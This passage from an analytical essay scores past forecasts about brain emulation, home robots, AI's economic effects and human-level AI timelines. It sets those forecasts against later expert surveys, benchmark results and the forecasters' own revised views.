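Just mapping a larger brain would cost billions of dollars. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate for mapping all 70 million neurons of a mouse brain. Imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million, and paying people to correct the software's tracing of the neurons would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. The total is about $100 to $300 per neuron. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) shows the cost falling towards about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would put a human brain map at about $86 billion. That would be at least a 100-fold fall in seven years. Since manual correction accounts for more than 95% of the 2023 estimate, such a fall seems possible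 only if AI takes over that work.

This undercuts Hanson's view of emulation as the faster route to human-level machines. If brain mapping has to wait for better AI, AI could well reach human level first, and emulation would no longer determine the date. It is still too early to call his "century or so" wrong, though. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* also estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work on emulation, and a field that small could speed up a lot with more funding.

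Rothblatt's digital copies are even harder to make if they must come from a person's brain. A copy without the person's memories would hardly count, and no one has yet read even one substantial memory from a static map of a brain. There is a $100,000 prize for the first team to do so, and Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, helps run a journal club tied to the prize.

Rothblatt has also promoted an easier method, in which software learns to imitate someone from their writings and recordings. A language model can already do this passably, and its makers can set it up to produce claims that it is alive. The literal forecast, that a computerized version of a person will say the person lives on, is therefore close to true. But this is very weak evidence that "people will no longer die", because a model trained on a dead person's letters would produce the same claim whether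 or not the person had survived in any form.

### Robots in the home

Brooks predicted that by 2037 most baby boomers would have robotic devices at home to help them stay independent. The youngest boomers will be about 73 that year, and the oldest about 91.

On a generous reading, a robot vacuum cleaner counts. It does a chore that many older people find hard, and Brooks says that one of the companies he founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. That total spans many years and includes replacements and households of all ages, so it falls well short of covering most baby boomers. But cheap devices can easily spread in ten years, and on this reading the forecast could easily come true, though it would have little to do with the brainlike computers the magazine had asked about.

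A robot that helps someone out of bed or onto the toilet would be much closer to what people need to stay at home. In January 2018, Brooks predicted that no robot would do several such tasks before 2028. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) found a few laboratory demonstrations of single tasks and no general solution in sight. By the middle of 2026, he was sure enough to mark the prediction as correct 18 months early, and he thought such robots were "much, much further away".

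His reasons are mostly mechanical. Carers constantly hold people up, which takes strength and a fine sense of force, and he thinks no current robot can do this safely. A walking robot strong enough for the job is heavy, and the danger if it falls grows roughly with the cube of its weight. Makers have responded with lighter robots, but these are too weak to support anyone. The emergency stop is also a problem, because a balancing robot may topple when its power goes off.

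Brooks said in January that no suitable home robot had shown it could get through a cluttered house and manage even a single step. He praised two that find their way well on one floor, Amazon's Astro and a vacuum cleaner made by Matic. He reported good progress with suction grippers but very little with fingers, and predicted that the dexterity of robots in use would remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. If he is right, his prediction about the baby boomers would have only about a year after 2036 to come true, at least on the stricter reading.

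Robot makers, or at least their investors, are more hopeful. Figure AI has raised almost $2 billion since 2022 for humanoid robots meant for work from manufacturing to elder care, according to a *New York Times* article reposted by Robust AI, Brooks's present company. 1X Technologies offered a home robot for $20,000, but its staff will control the machine remotely for some of the work, partly to teach it new tasks. It could still help an older person that way. Brooks has a commercial reason to doubt humanoids because he makes wheeled warehouse robots, but some people who build humanoids agree with him. He quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report from December 2025 in which several company leaders called their own field overhyped, and one compared today's humanoids to the Newton, Apple's failed hand-held computer.

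Brooks marks his "not before 2028" prediction as a success in his table, though he admits that he was a little too optimistic overall and had expected more research money for elder care. His scoring needs some care, because slow progress can only help a prediction of this kind. His answer to Spectrum about baby boomers predicts that something will happen by a certain date, so the same slow progress makes it less likely to come true.

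Brooks also changed his forecast for dogs, though less than it seems. In 2017 he gave 50 to 100 years for machines as intelligent and conscious as dogs, which means 2067 at the earliest. Seven months later he predicted a robot that "seems as intelligent, as attentive, and as faithful, as a dog", no earlier than 2048. The later prediction drops consciousness and covers only how the robot seems, so observers could judge it. Because 2048 is a lower limit, the prediction is also compatible with 2067. A convincing robot dog in 2055 would fit the 2018 prediction without disproving the 2017 one, since it might not be conscious.

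### Jobs and growth

Hanson imagined an economy that doubled every month, which would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. His claims about growth and jobs apply only once machines as capable as brains exist, so the 2026 labour market can't refute them. It can show at most whether weaker machines have begun to have a similar effect.

The evidence on whether AI is displacing workers is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *No Widespread Displacement* (2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Hiring of young people in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a cause other than AI, at least there. If AI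 is displacing anyone so far, it seems to be people early in their careers in certain occupations, which is very far from displacing people in almost all tasks.

Economic growth is even further from what Hanson described. An economy that grows 3% a year takes about 23 years to double. In *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics*, Epoch AI estimated that official US figures understate growth by about 0.3 percentage points, mainly because they miss part of the value NVIDIA creates. Adding that to 3% would shorten the doubling time to 21 years.

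Hanson expected such a jump because factories can turn out computers quickly, whereas people take decades to raise and train. Part of this is already visible. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, and in October it argued that the machines now under construction could run more AI agents than the United States has workers. But the chips need buildings and electricity, and a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. Hanson's economy would double about 25 times in that period, so it could exist only if machines also took over construction and built far faster than people can.

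## Surveys of experts and what the ten have said since

A survey of researchers published a month before the feature suggests that the disagreement among Spectrum's hand-picked contributors was not unusually wide. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) wrote to 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied in May and June 2016. The 21% response rate could have biased the results, but those who replied differed little in seniority, citations, gender or country from a sample of those who didn't.

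The central question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Kurzweil predicted something close to this in the feature, but without the condition about cost. The combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2061 and 10% by 2025. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia gave a 50% chance within 30 years, and those who had been undergraduates in North America gave the same chance within 74 years. Neither seniority nor citations predicted who would give an early date. Grace and colleagues also cite a 2017 survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, in which the median roboticist chose 2065 and the median AI expert 2061, so Brooks's profession doesn't explain why his date was so much later.

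### How wording moves the answers

Some researchers answered a different version of the question, in which they considered particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, before estimating when machines would be able to do every job. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the median answers to both versions as years from 2016, and the table converts these to dates.

| What machines can do | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
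|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2031 | 2056 | 2116 |
| Every job | 2066 | 2106 | 2216 |

Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every job. The dates for jobs should be no later than the dates for tasks, yet the researchers' date for even odds was 50 years later for jobs. They probably think of more obstacles when they picture a specific job, such as a surgeon's, than when they are asked about "every task".

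Brooks's "well over 100 years" looks extreme compared with the survey dates for tasks, since the median researcher gave machines a 90% chance by 2116. But it is only somewhat later than the date by which researchers gave machines a 50% chance for jobs. Kurzweil's 2029 looks extreme compared with the job dates, since it is 37 years before the date by which they gave machines a 10% chance.

Answers also depended on whether the survey asked for a year or a probability. Researchers asked for the year with a 50% chance of success typically gave one 40 years away, but those asked for the chance of success within 40 years typically said 30%. The published date of 2061 also depends partly on the statistical method. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that analysts have to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and that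 both steps require judgement.

Hanson's estimate of two to four centuries is probably due in part to how he asked the question. He had found that asking about past progress gave much later dates than asking directly, so AI Impacts included a version of his question in its survey.

Bostrom's "small number of decades" was closer to what experts usually answered when asked directly. He had helped run one of the earlier surveys, in 2012 and 2013, described in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). Its standard was lower: a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. AI Impacts found that the median dates in comparable earlier surveys ranged from 2035 to 2050.

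Experts disagreed even when they were asked the same question. Of the 18 people who gave Martin Ford a date for his 2018 book, Kurzweil said 2029 and Brooks said 2200.

### How the short-range forecasts did

The researchers surveyed in 2016 also gave dates for 32 narrower milestones, which can be checked sooner than their forecast for 2061. These included folding laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee, writing simple Python programs, and building a two-legged robot that could beat the fastest human runners over 5 kilometres. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, checked how many had been reached by February 2023. The researchers had expected about nine, and Levermore counted ten, with a 90% confidence range of 7 to 15 because some milestones were hard to judge.

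Levermore also calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability given for each milestone and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if not). A perfect forecaster gets 0, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. The researchers got 0.19. If they had expected everything to take one and a half times as long, or only two-thirds as long, their score would have been about 0.26 or 0.27. So on the whole their predictions were neither too slow nor too fast.

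This result is decent but not impressive. Someone who knew only that ten milestones would happen could have scored 0.21 by giving every milestone on the list a 31% chance. The researchers did know something about which would come first, since randomly swapping their dates among the milestones worsened the score to 0.31. They expected milestones in text and coding too late, and those in games and robotics too early. Levermore's method put them at a slight disadvantage because it rounded their probabilities down, so a milestone with a 10% chance after three years and 50% after ten counted as 10%.

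Most of the progress that makes Marcus's estimate of 20 to 50 years for reading look too long also came after February 2023. The researchers expected 20 of the 32 milestones within ten years, a period that ended in mid-2026, so a new count would be a much better test.

### Newer surveys and faster progress

AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023. The 2023 round had 2,778 respondents and nearly identical questions, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The estimated date for machines that could do every job moved from 2164 in the 2022 round to 2116 in the 2023 round, according to the review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). The 2016 estimate had been 2138, so the date first moved later and then much earlier. The latest shift shows how opinion changed after a year of striking language models. It doesn't prove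 the 2022 estimate wrong, because both dates are still far off.

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has asked a standing panel of experts more precise questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's 339 members, who include highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy specialists. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. People had solved one of these seven famous mathematical problems. A quarter of the experts gave more than 81%, and another quarter gave less than 30%.

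The Riemann hypothesis is on the list, so its proof in November 2026 settled the question 14 years before the deadline. That doesn't make a 60% forecast a mistake, but the early date counts against the quarter who thought the event unlikely, and it suggests that many of the others expected a longer wait.

In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AGI would arrive. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mostly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this did happen, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters,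 people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, said 2047.

The panel gives an 80% chance that AGI comes at all and, if it does, a 50% chance that it comes by 2050, which makes a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. On the panel's other figures, even odds would fall around 2057. That is almost the same year as the 2016 median for "every task", although the new definition excludes manual work and allows higher costs.

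The institute didn't report a change in the AGI year since 2025. It repeated a different question, about AI's effect on society by 2040, on a ten-point scale where 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These changes are fairly small, but the panel answered between 20 April and 11 May, before the autumn's results in mathematics.

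### Which forecasters were too slow

That October, Benjamin Todd, a cofounder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared several groups' forecasts for benchmarks, company revenue and the use of AI at work with about 18 months of results (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Things the company heads said would happen in six months generally took six to 18 months.

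AI's progress in mathematics surprised nearly everyone. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem like the Millennium Prize Problems. Todd put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%. Todd also notes that Marcus called a more optimistic forecast by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, "pure fantasy". On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems, the median expert in the institute's survey had expected a score of 75% by 2030, but the best score was 94% by September 2026.

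The evidence from programming is similar. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best model to solve 33% of a set of hard coding problems by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025. A reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five.

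Todd's ranking is much less certain than the finding that most people expected slower progress than occurred. Todd used a handful of measures, and many of them depend on whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue, so anyone who bet that it would could be right on all of those at once. Fast progress also makes the boldest group look the most skilful, whereas a slowdown would have made them look foolish. The company leaders mostly made loose remarks, which are hard to score fairly against numerical forecasts. Todd also notes that most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

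Forecasters did better in other comparisons. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The forecasters were about right on a test of AI research skills, but 20 points too low on a test of hacking skills. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions from 2022 on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and found that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate. It is therefore too early to say that superforecasters are generally worse than experts at forecasting, though they seem to have been worse at foreseeing the last two years of AI.

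### Kurzweil and Brooks since 2017

Kurzweil and Brooks, whose predictions were near opposite ends of the feature's range, have reacted very differently to this progress. Kurzweil still expects the breakthrough around 2029, according to *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026), a Hungarian news report published by itmania.hu in September.

However, he has changed the standard he attaches to the date. In an interview with *The Guardian* that ZME Science quotes, he defined human-level AI as matching the most skilled people in a domain, and said it would arrive by 2029 "in most respects". He added that AI might need a few more years for skills such as writing Oscar-winning screenplays. In TWiT's *Beyond AGI*, he described AGI as matching "what an expert in every field can do, all at the same time". His 2017 answer did not require AI to match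 top experts and allowed no exceptions, and anyone who scores it in 2029 should use its original wording.

Kurzweil's reasons are weaker than his confidence suggests. He called his estimate "actually conservative" because Elon Musk expected AGI within two years, but those two years have since passed. He also cites his own count that 86% of the 147 predictions he made in 1999 about 2009 were right to within a year.

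His main argument is about the price of computing. On Science Friday, he said that the latest hardware on his chart did 135 billion calculations per second, and that matching people would take about a trillion. Since the chart tracks what a fixed amount of money buys, he presumably meant a trillion per dollar. That is about 7.4 times as much, which would take a little over four years at Schmidhuber's rate, so 2029 roughly fits. But it isn't clear why human-level AI should arrive when a dollar buys that much computing rather than a tenth or a hundred times as much. If he meant the total a machine needs, a single NVIDIA chip announced in 2017 could already do about a hundred times that.

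He also still hopes that people will merge with AI. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), he called machine intelligence "a way of us expanding who we are". He now advises Subsense, which works on connecting brains to computers, so he has a commercial interest in this part of his forecast.

Brooks sounds less certain than he did in 2017, when he wrote that the recent successes of AI were nothing like general intelligence. In *Does until it doesn’t and doesn’t until it does*, an essay from 8 November, Brooks (2026) credits neural networks and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) with "tremendous success after success". He writes of their limits, "How far can they go? We do not know."

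He bases his argument for caution on the history of steam power. Steam engines began pumping water out of coal mines in 1712 and later transformed factories, railways and shipping, but they were unsuitable for aircraft. He thinks today's methods may likewise reach their limits, and that researchers should start on their successors now because those will need decades of work.

This is sensible advice about research, but it only weakly supports the date Brooks gave in 2017. Steam power kept producing major innovations for nearly two centuries, and its history doesn't show whether neural networks will stall before or after they reach human level. If we don't know how far current methods can go, we can't be confident that human-level AI is more than a century away. Brooks could still defend the date by pointing to robots and consciousness, which he added to the question himself, and he remains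 far more confident that capable robots will be slow to arrive.
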